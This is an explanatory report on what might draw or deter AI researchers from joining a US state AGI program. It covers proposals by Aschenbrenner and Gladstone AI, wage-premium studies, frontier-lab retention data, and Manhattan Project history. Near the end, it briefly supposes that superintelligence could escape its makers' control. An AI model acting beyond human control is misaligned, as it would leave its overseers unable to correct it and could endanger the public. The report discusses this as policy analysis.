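# Non-monetary draws and deterrents for AI researchers joining a state AGI program

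## What would a state AGI program ask of a researcher?

A state AGI program is a government-owned or government-directed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. The United States has no known program of this kind as of December 2026. The most capable AI models come from a few companies, known as frontier labs, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government that wanted to overtake or absorb these companies would need researchers and a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models. A state can buy or requisition compute, but researchers have to agree to come, and a government could probably not pay them what they earn now. Recruitment would then depend largely on draws and deterrents, the features of a job other than pay that make a researcher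 more or less willing to take it.

What a researcher would be agreeing to depends on the program's legal form. If the state sets up a new government laboratory, it hires people away from their current employers, and each researcher decides whether to apply. If it directs several companies to merge, it acquires their staff, who then decide whether to stay. Under a contract, private labs keep their employees, offices and pay scales, and the government attaches conditions to the work, as it does with the makers of military aircraft. The legal form can also change the effect of a condition. A background investigation reduces the number of applicants to a new laboratory, but in a merger or under a contract it removes people who are already doing the work.

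### What three proposals expect of staff

The proposal with the most official standing contains the least about staff. It comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress tasked with reporting on how trade with China affects national security. The commission's first recommendation in 2024, which appears in both its *2024 Executive Summary* and its *Recommendations*, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The original Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

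The newsletter post *questions unasked and unanswered*, from Hyperdimensional, quotes a passage in which two specific actions accompany the recommendation. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items that the AI industry needs a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first. Both actions concern companies and goods and set no terms for researchers. Tong reports in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategies. All of this best fits the contract form, in which researchers would keep their employers and deal with the state mainly through security clauses. The comparison with the Manhattan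 Project suggests a much stricter arrangement, and it is unclear from the two actions which one the commission had in mind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had given a much more concrete forecast in June 2024. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* on the future of AI, predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone likes it. He considers outright nationalisation possible, but thinks a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government is more likely, modelled on the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The other arrangement he considers more likely is a merger to which the labs agree "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

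Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, undergo extreme vetting and live with constant monitoring. They would work in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building protected against eavesdropping where people handle highly classified material. They would also accept "reduced freedom to leave", though Aschenbrenner does not say whether this means long notice periods, limits on travel or a bar on working for competitors. Authority over their work would pass from company chief executives to a government chain of command. He argues that superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, will at first be mainly a military weapon, and that democracies put such weapons under elected governments. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

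Aschenbrenner assumes people will join. He describes the work as a duty and expects life at the site to resemble San Francisco's AI scene, with the same small circle of colleagues and fewer comforts. His guess carries some weight because he is an insider. He also reports that most of his friends in San Francisco, once they considered the idea, found it obvious that AGI would end up as a government project. That is weak evidence about recruitment, since people can be sure a project is coming without wanting to work on it.

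Harris and Harris (2025) describe the conditions of work in far more detail in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They wrote it for Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, after a year of interviews with over 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They leave open whether the government should nationalise the labs, put them under contract or influence them from a distance with money and infrastructure. In practice, they think, the project would have to be a public-private partnership, probably overseen by the Department of Energy. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they spoke to, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such work well from day to day.

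The demands Harris and Harris would place on staff start with vetting. Investigators would ask in detail where a researcher's family lives and where the researcher has travelled, and would check the answers against other records. Monitoring would continue after hiring and cover people's communications, and staff would hand over their own phones and laptops for review. Harris and Harris admit that such measures slow down research and frustrate researchers. They want a faster route to a security clearance, the official permission to see classified information that follows a background investigation, and a way to clear and hire talented people from other countries. A senior researcher at one lab told them that well over half of frontier-lab researchers were born abroad, including both naturalised US citizens and foreign nationals. They also propose an executive order that would let labs hire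 and dismiss people on the basis of these checks, so researchers could lose private jobs without ever having applied to work for the government.

Harris and Harris propose no terms on researchers' freedom to leave. They mention press reports from China, where the AI company DeepSeek has apparently made some employees hand in their passports and local officials have phoned headhunters to warn them off its staff. They cite this as a sign of how seriously the Chinese state takes AI, and do not recommend copying it. It shows that such restrictions can reach researchers who still work for a private company.

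Researchers would also have to move. The interviewees with security backgrounds favoured new buildings in remote places, because spies can easily hide listening equipment in a dense city. Harris and Harris concede that some researchers may refuse to leave San Francisco for a remote site under close surveillance, but they suspect that many of the best will accept, because many frontier researchers regard their work as "a calling rather than a job" and would hate to be left behind. This is the passage in the three proposals that bears most directly on recruitment, and it rests on an impression from interviews. They report no survey asking researchers whether they would take such a post. Their contacts may well be more willing than the average employee of a frontier lab, since some of the people they had talked to over the years were whistleblowers and one had urged them to recommend nationalisation.

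The proposed chain of command borrows from the control of nuclear weapons. Major decisions would need the approval of several leaders, each responsible for a different concern, such as strategy, security or control of the AI itself. In return for the surveillance, researchers would get some protection: direct and constant contact with the people overseeing the project, safeguards for whistleblowers, and a duty to report problems. The project would also set aside a significant amount of compute for research on keeping advanced AI under control, which, according to the proposal, commercial labs have little incentive to do. But the proposal also requires the project to take part in offensive operations from its first day, including efforts to disrupt Chinese AI projects, so researchers who joined for the sake of safety would be working for an organisation that does both.

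All three proposals use the Manhattan Project as a reference point, but some people with experience of government AI work think it is the wrong one. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo program. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They write that each program cost about 0.4 percent of US national income a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today, but that the army ran the Manhattan Project in secret while civilians ran Apollo in public. They argue that a secret, military AGI project would feed public suspicion of AI, and that trying to lock up knowledge already spread around the world would probably fail and hold back American progress. They don't discuss recruitment, but an open civilian program could drop several of the conditions that Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI take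 for granted. Some vetting would probably remain, since Chessen and Martell also want to protect expensive models from theft.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The US government has adopted none of these plans. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a personal blog's review of the 2024 forecasts, found that by 21 May 2026 the labs had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, though some of the forecast deadlines are not until 2027 or 2028. Several federal initiatives have names that might lead a newcomer to mistake them for an AGI program.

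The largest is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year and adds $159 million for 12 projects that have reached a second phase, or about $13 million each. One of the 12 will build a computer simulation of an experimental fusion device. Others cover enzyme design, geothermal reservoirs and the running of particle accelerators. These posts are for scientists who want to use AI in their own fields, so filling them would be little evidence that frontier-lab staff would move to a secret site to build AGI.

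The Super Intelligence Force is a small team of senior officials with other jobs, and none of the reports cited here describes a laboratory or research posts. Trump, who has tried to rename AI "super intelligence", announced it on 4 October 2026. Its task, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice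 president and the treasury secretary. The week before the announcement, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which falls far short of a merger under state direction. The Associated Press said the accord would in effect leave them to police themselves.

Two smaller government offices also work on AI. The Pentagon has renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want the office to publish more about itself, as it did under its old name. The Commerce Department has CAISSI, a small centre that tests AI models but does not build them. No researcher therefore has a real offer from a state AGI program to accept or refuse, so evidence on how researchers would respond has to come from labour economics, earlier state science, surveys and how governments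 have treated AI researchers in 2025 and 2026.

### Pay and the other terms

Pay would be the weakest part of a new government laboratory's offer. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, had a ceiling of $195,200 a year in 2025. In June of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, about 500 years' pay at that ceiling. Offers that large, if Altman described them correctly, went to very few people and are not typical of frontier labs, but an AGI program would want some of those people. The pay gap also depends on the program's form. Companies under contract could keep paying salaries and shares as before. Private contractors already run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the staff of those laboratories are not on the General Schedule. Scientists do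 sometimes give up pay for work they value, so the other terms matter.

| Feature of the program | Draw or deterrent | What it would mean for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Public mission | Draw | Work for the public instead of for shareholders |
| Patriotism | Draw | Service to one's own country |
| Fear of a rival | Draw | A part in stopping another state from building AGI first |
| Concern for safety | Draw | A chance to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI |
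| Access to compute | Draw | More computing power for experiments than other employers offer |
| Secrecy | Deterrent | Silence outside work, and knowledge of one's own task only |
| Publication bans | Deterrent | No papers, or papers only after government review |
| Isolation and monitoring | Deterrent | A remote site, and checks on private devices |
| Military command | Deterrent | Orders from officers, and military uses of the results |
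| Loyalty investigations | Deterrent | Inquiries into family, travel and foreign ties |
| Political interference | Deterrent | Changes of leadership or purpose for political reasons |
| Restricted careers afterwards | Deterrent | Limits on later employers, travel and writing |

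## How much pay do scientists give up for work they value?

Economists put a price on a feature of a job using its compensating differential, which is the extra pay a worker needs to accept an unpleasant feature or the pay a worker gives up for a pleasant one. If two jobs are alike except that one is dangerous, the employer offering the dangerous one usually has to pay more. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* traces the idea back at least to Adam Smith in 1776.

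The pay one person would give up can be measured by comparing reservation wages, the lowest pay at which that person would take each job. Suppose a biologist would need at least $100,000 a year to accept a research post where she could publish her results, and at least $130,000 if she could not. Publishing is then worth $30,000 a year to her. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach call this difference the required wage premium, and reserve "compensating differential" for the pay gap that emerges in the labour market as a whole.

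An employer that needs ten biologists out of thousands can hire the ten who care least about publishing and pay them almost nothing extra to give it up. A state AGI program would have less choice. Aschenbrenner's plan calls for a few hundred researchers from a small pool with the right experience, so the program might have to satisfy people who care a great deal about publishing.

### How economists measure the price

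Comparing pay across jobs often gives the wrong answer because able scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom, which makes freedom seem to raise pay. Economists later followed the same workers from job to job, which removes fixed differences in ability. Lavetti (2023) reviews this history in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* and concludes that the newer method reduced the old bias but revealed others. For example, people seldom change jobs at random, and someone who moves to a better employer may gain both pay and pleasant conditions.

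Many young scientists hold several job offers before they accept one. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared offers made to the same person at about the same time, so differences in ability cannot explain why one pays more than another. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral post and looking for long-term work. His main sample had 164 offers to 66 people, as Williams (2015) tells economics students at MIT in *Scientific workforce*. For each offer, he recorded the base salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the candidate could continue their postdoctoral research.

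When Stern compared offers made to different people, he found no discount, and employers more open to science even tended to pay more. When he compared offers made to the same person, the employers most open to science paid less. Economists usually quote his estimate of the discount for permission to publish as about 25 percent. The discount remained when he left out universities, which differ from companies in many other ways. He also checked that accepted offers resembled rejected ones, and that people with several offers resembled people with one.

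The size of the discount depends on two forces that pull in opposite directions. In Stern's model, as Williams sets it out, the wage of a scientist with ability γ is

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α)S

Here S is 1 if the employer allows open science and 0 otherwise, and β₀ is what each unit of ability is worth to the employer without open science. The scientist's taste for open science is α, the productivity gain from contact with outside researchers is β, and φ is the share of that gain that reaches her pay. Openness lowers the wage only if α is larger than φβ. The measured discount is α minus φβ, so the taste alone may be worth more than 25 percent.

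However, some of that taste for science may be self-interest. A biologist who publishes builds a reputation that later employers will pay for, so a low salary now may lead to a higher one in ten years, and she may lose nothing over her career. Stern's data cannot separate this motive from a love of science.

The estimate has other weaknesses as a guide to AI. The sample is small and covers only scientists in one field at the start of their careers. Stern used base salary, while much of the pay at frontier labs comes as shares. He also had to assume that open employers did not differ from closed ones in some other way that affected pay. The result is good evidence that scientists will trade some pay for the freedom to publish, but it is little guide to how anyone would choose if they stood to lose millions of dollars.

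Stern's figure is an average, and the scientists behind it may differ widely. Sauermann and Roach first surveyed 1,400 life scientists who were about to enter the job market. They asked each for the lowest pay they would accept in industrial research posts that differed only in the chance to publish. Some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. The published version, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), drew on more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to look for work in industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

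Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, found that the extra pay candidates wanted for giving up publishing was higher among those who cared more about recognition from peers and contributing to society, and lower among those who cared more about money. It was also higher among candidates from top institutions and those who thought themselves very able. They conclude that abler scientists cost an employer no less than others if they may publish, and more if they may not. A secretive employer can find people who don't mind secrecy, but they will on average be less able.

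These were answers to hypothetical questions, and the candidates partly judged their own ability. The results also may not apply to frontier labs, which already restrict what their staff publish. Researchers who would refuse such limits at any salary have probably gone elsewhere, so the people a state would want to hire may ask for less money to give up publishing than Stern's biologists did.

Scientists give up similar amounts of pay for other job features. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* reports that high-ability graduates in start-ups, who value autonomy and the chance to work on the newest technology, earn roughly 20 percent less than their peers in established firms. The paper compares different people, so it lacks the main strength of Stern's design, although looking only at high-ability graduates helps. A state program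 could offer new technology, but probably not much autonomy.

In a 2008 model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, which Williams also presents, scientists ask for more pay when an employer chooses their projects. A scientist who could earn R elsewhere asks for R + (1 − p)z, where p is the probability that the employer chooses the project she would have chosen, and z is the extra pay she would need to work only on projects she wouldn't have chosen. If z is $80,000 a year and she expects to disagree with the employer a quarter of the time, she asks for an extra $20,000. Universities avoid paying this premium by letting scientists choose their own projects, but they then cannot direct the work, as a government racing to build AGI would want to.

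*A revealed preference analysis of PhD students' choices over employment outcomes* ranks jobs by how much graduates want them, but doesn't estimate how much pay they would give up. It compares large and small graduating classes at two major European universities. In a year with many graduates, the best jobs fill up or pay less, so the jobs whose share of graduates falls in those years are the ones graduates most want. By this test, PhDs valued highly ranked universities and research-intensive companies equally. This is mildly encouraging for employers outside industry, but highly ranked universities have few of the deterrents of a secret program.

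### Closing a tenfold gap

A state AGI program might have to make up for a far larger loss than 20 or 25 percent. If a frontier lab pays a researcher $3 million a year and a government laboratory would pay $300,000, the researcher would take a 90 percent pay cut. Comparing this with the studies above requires an assumption about how much less an extra dollar matters to someone who already has a lot of money. A common choice is logarithmic utility, under which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of money, so losing a quarter of one's income reduces satisfaction equally at $100,000 and at $10 million.

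Under this assumption, the loss from the fall in pay is ln(3,000,000/300,000) = ln 10 = 2.30. A feature that makes up for a 25 percent pay cut is worth −ln 0.75 = 0.29, so the program would need about eight such features (2.30/0.29 ≈ 8). Equivalently, eight successive 25 percent pay cuts leave 0.75⁸, or about 10 percent, of the original salary.

The program described in the previous section has five draws rather than eight, and it also has seven deterrents. If each draw were worth as much to the researcher as publishing was to Stern's biologists, and the deterrents didn't matter to her, she would still want 0.75⁵ (about 24%) of her old pay, or about $710,000 a year.

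The result is very different for a researcher with large savings. If she has already saved $30 million and is choosing between $15 million and $1.5 million for five years' work, she will end up with either $45 million or $31.5 million. Taking the lower offer is then a loss of ln(45/31.5) = 0.36, the same as a 30 percent pay cut for someone with no savings. One feature worth 0.29 would make up for most of that loss. That feature alone would be enough if the program raised its pay to $750,000 a year, and two such features would be enough even if it paid nothing.

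For the same reason, deterrents matter more to richer researchers. With no savings and $15 million on offer, a researcher would give up $3.75 million to avoid a condition as bad as a 25 percent pay cut. With $30 million in savings and the same offer, she would give up $11.25 million. She can afford to take a government post or to refuse one because she dislikes the monitoring. Once the pay gap matters to her only about as much as one or two job features, her decision depends mainly on whether the draws outweigh the deterrents.

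These results depend on the assumption that the value of money rises with its logarithm. The table below shows how many features are needed under three assumptions about the value of money. In each row, one feature is worth a 25 percent pay cut to someone with no savings who would earn $15 million over the five years.

| How the value of money changes with wealth | Features needed with no savings | Features needed with $30 million saved |
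|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts the same (utility = wealth) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Each extra dollar counts for less (utility = ln wealth) | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| The value of a dollar falls faster still (utility = −1/wealth) | 27 | 0.4 |

If people value every dollar equally, their savings don't affect how much pay they will give up. This may be true of people who plan to give their money away, because a charity can use the fortieth million almost as well as the first. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches gifts of shares, according to 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an article in Chinese on the company's stock market flotation. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the match is up to three to one. Some staff who want to do good may therefore have the best reason to keep earning, even if a public mission appeals to them. A government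 would have to persuade them that their work for it would do more good than their donations.

The calculation also leaves out taxes, and it spreads savings over the same five years when they may have to last forty. Someone who expects to live on $30 million for the rest of her life, without another large salary, will feel less rich than the example implies.

### Offers that AI researchers turned down

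The AI labour market of 2025 and 2026 offers a rough test, because a few researchers appeared to turn down very large sums. In mid-2025 Meta, which was hiring for a new superintelligence team, approached people at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) repeats a Wired report that Meta offered several of them between $200 million and more than $1 billion over several years, and that nobody accepted. Meta's communications director replied that the company had approached only a handful of people, that one offer was sizeable and that the details were wrong.

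The best-known case is Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered him a package of up to $1.5 billion over several years. TechSpot's *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers* explains that the amount depended on bonuses and Meta's share price. Meta called the figures exaggerated. Tulloch declined, but he joined Meta a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

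Two other founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with Sam Schoenholz from the founding team (Fortune, 2026). By August, four co-founders had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

These anecdotes are weak evidence of how much pay scientists will give up for work they value. They involve a handful of people, the company disputes the sums, and the most famous refusal lasted only months. The founders also owned part of a start-up that might have made them very rich, so they may have turned Meta down for another chance at a fortune. None of these people had to choose between a frontier salary and a tenth of it.

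### Who stays at which lab

Retention figures cover many more people. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figure was 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Anthropic kept its lead even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to match Meta's pay offers.

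Anthropic was a private company whose value was rising fast, and its staff held shares, so they may have stayed for the money rather than the mission. Some rivals kept staff through strict non-compete agreements (Fortune, 2025), so staying was not always a free choice. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that the start-ups' small staffs and short histories make their retention hard to judge.

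Zeki Data, a British firm, has newer data on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, drawn from public information. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, while it also tightened its rules on publishing.

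These ratios depend on growth as well as loyalty, since a company that is hiring quickly will have a high ratio even if many people leave. Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152 percent a year and OpenAI's by 97 percent. If 2025 was a typical year, Anthropic's departures equaled about 7 percent of its staff at the start of the year, and OpenAI's about 21 percent. Anthropic still lost a smaller share of its staff, but the gap is narrower than in the raw ratios.

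Departures from DeepMind are harder to explain by a single motive. Current and former employees told Nolan about low morale, cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to Google's products. Axios reports that top researchers care about compute, influence over what gets built and freedom in their technical approach, as well as pay. This is fair evidence that non-monetary features affect the choice between well-paid jobs. It doesn't show how much pay researchers would give up for those features, because almost all of these people moved to employers that also paid very well.

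### What researchers do once they are rich

If the logarithmic calculation is right, wealth should make researchers more willing to take poorly paid work, and many researchers are now wealthy. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its 5,300 employees held shares worth about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). At least 400 early hires held $100 million or more, so a typical employee probably had less than the average. The researcher with $30 million in the worked example could plausibly be an Anthropic employee.

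Employees cannot yet get most of this money. Those other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day, and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The share price also fell below the offer price within three trading days. An employee who held $44 million in shares and counted only the $4.4 million she could sell at once would need about four features worth 25 percent each to accept the government post. She would need only one if she trusted the full value of her shares. It is therefore too early to see the effect of the flotation, which Palazzolo treated as an open question that day in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

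In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, or up to $11 million each on average. One former employee said the luxury colleagues most often mentioned buying was an espresso machine, according to 虎嗅网. Many Anthropic employees plan to buy family homes and help relatives, and some are considering donations worth millions, according to a New York Times report cited in Kanchwala's *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth*. How employees spend their money is weak evidence of which job they would take next, though those with modest tastes may not need a second fortune.

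There are also signs that people who are already wealthy still want more money. A financial adviser told Axios that engineers with large shareholdings often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Some researchers expect AI to take over much of their work, which would leave them only a few years to earn at today's rates. Five years in a government laboratory would then take up most of their remaining high-paid years. According to a person familiar with his views, Amodei has worried that new recruits are coming to Anthropic for the money. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a divide between staff who believe in the mission and staff who were hoping for the flotation.

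A few people have left frontier labs for reasons of conscience. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before the flotation, because he thought AI labs were gambling with people's lives (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Joe Benton and Josh Engels moved into independent safety research the same month (International Business Times, *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google*, 2026). These are anecdotes too, and people who leave a company usually keep the shares they have earned, so it is unclear how much any of them gave up.

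Departures should be more informative from spring 2027, when most Anthropic employees will be able to sell their shares. Where they go will matter more than how many leave, because a researcher with $40 million can afford to take a government salary, start a company, work for a charity or retire.

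## Does fear of a rival bring scientists into state service?

Fear of a German bomb brought physicists into the Manhattan Project, and some advocates of a state AGI program now appeal to a similar fear of China. Their argument has four premises: a decisive technology is feasible, an adversary is close to having it, the researcher's own state can get there first, and the researcher's work would change the outcome. All four must hold, so modest doubts about each add up. A researcher who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴).

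The premise that one's own work would change the outcome looks especially weak. If 300 researchers contributing equally would need two years to build AGI, one more would bring the finish forward by about two and a half days. That matters only if the rival would have finished in those days. If the rival is equally likely to finish on any date from a year before the program to a year after it, the chance of that is about 1 in 300. Someone who expects a rival's victory to mean permanent dictatorship may still think a 1 in 300 chance of preventing it justifies a large sacrifice. The strength of the motive therefore depends heavily on how bad a person thinks losing would be.

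### The race against Germany

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can be split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep the idea secret. In the summer of 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that a large mass of uranium might soon sustain a chain reaction, and that this could lead to extremely powerful bombs. Einstein also told Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

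At this stage, scientists were trying to persuade the state to work on a bomb. Roosevelt's government set up a committee and spent $6,000 on early experiments. Roosevelt approved a serious effort only in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. In Britain, too, refugees made the first push. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium, and argued that the best defence against a German bomb would be the threat to retaliate with one.

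Refugee physicists on the Manhattan Project had personal reasons to fear Germany. Hans Bethe had lost his university post there because his mother was Jewish, and Enrico Fermi had left Italy when its racial laws threatened his wife. Many had also studied or worked with leading German physicists, so they had good reason to think Germany might be ahead in building an atomic bomb. Few AI researchers have a comparable history with China. According to the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), Chinese researchers come to American labs for higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues.

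Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, explained more fully than most why he worked on the atomic bomb. He found the idea of building one abhorrent, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation if Germany used one. Miller (2005) reprints his account of this reasoning in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, where Rotblat adds that he never imagined the Allies using the bomb, even against Germany. He arrived at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in New Mexico, in early 1944.

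Rotblat's reason for being on the project soon weakened. In March 1944 its head, General Leslie Groves, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that he felt deeply betrayed. He also saw that the war in Europe would probably end before the bomb was ready. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

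Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat gave several reasons why the others stayed. The one he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would hurt their careers. In his view, however, most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

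Rotblat published these explanations forty years later. When he left, security officers forbade him to discuss his departure with colleagues, many of whom probably did not know in 1944 that the German project had failed. For them the threat ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945, only ten weeks before the first bomb test. Staying ten more weeks to finish a job is much weaker evidence of indifference than staying for years. Some who had doubts also tried to influence the bomb's use from inside, as Szilard did with a petition.

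Leaving was also hard. When Rotblat asked to go, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted them, but he had to tell colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York. According to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him, American authorities nearly blocked his departure. Other scientists who wanted to leave might reasonably have expected similar treatment.

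Fear of a German bomb brought scientists to Los Alamos, which opened in 1943, but Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942. Fear of a rival can therefore draw very able scientists even when the rival has already dropped out. But the Manhattan Project doesn't show how much pay scientists would give up because of that fear, because Los Alamos paid academics roughly what their universities had paid them, and most physicists in wartime expected to do some kind of war work anyway.

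### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years before the date American intelligence had considered most likely. Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The government's main scientific advisory panel on atomic energy, chaired by former Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash program. Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further than the majority and called the weapon an evil thing "in any light". President Harry Truman overruled the panel in January 1950.

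Teller had asked Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, to come back. Bethe was tempted but refused, partly because a friend convinced him that the world left after a hydrogen war would not be worth preserving. He then campaigned publicly against the hydrogen bomb. He changed his mind after the Korean War began in June 1950, at first hoping to show that the bomb could not be built. In early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. Bethe reasoned that the Soviets could find it too, and he spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos helping to build the bomb.

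Bethe's moral view of the weapon seems to have changed much less than his view of the facts. The war made the Soviet Union look more dangerous, and the new design made the bomb look feasible for both sides. He also thought others would build it without him, which weakens the idea that his own work would change the outcome. He joined partly because he hoped to argue for disarmament from inside, and he later wished he had been a more consistent idealist.

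Bethe's case suggests that some researchers who at first refuse to join a state AGI program might do so after a military crisis or a technical breakthrough. His fear of a rival was well founded, since Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb and tested one in 1953. But Bethe could consult for the government for months at a time and then return to his professorship at Cornell. A program that limited its staff's freedom to leave, as Aschenbrenner proposes, could not offer hesitant researchers that arrangement.

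### The argument about China

Aschenbrenner applies the argument that a rival might get there first to AI in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition forces with better sensors and guided weapons destroyed Iraq's army, which had much older equipment, in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks superintelligence could even defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding submarines that are now almost impossible to locate. If progress became fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

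He then argues that China could catch up. In 2024 it could already make AI chips only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and over the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal the algorithms, because American labs guarded them poorly. This gives him a reason for an individual to join a locked-down state program, since without such security, work done at a private lab might help China almost as much as the United States.

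Aschenbrenner also argues for speed on safety grounds, because a country with a two-year lead could pause to check that its systems were under control, but with only two months it would probably rush. He considers a treaty with China unrealistic because either side could break it and race to superintelligence before the other could respond.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept his main assumption for the sake of argument in *The Manhattan Trap* and conclude that it makes racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country complete military dominance, its rivals would have good reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat the world's strongest armies would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, a few officials or executives would gain so much power that American democracy might not survive,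 although protecting democracy is one of the main reasons given for racing.

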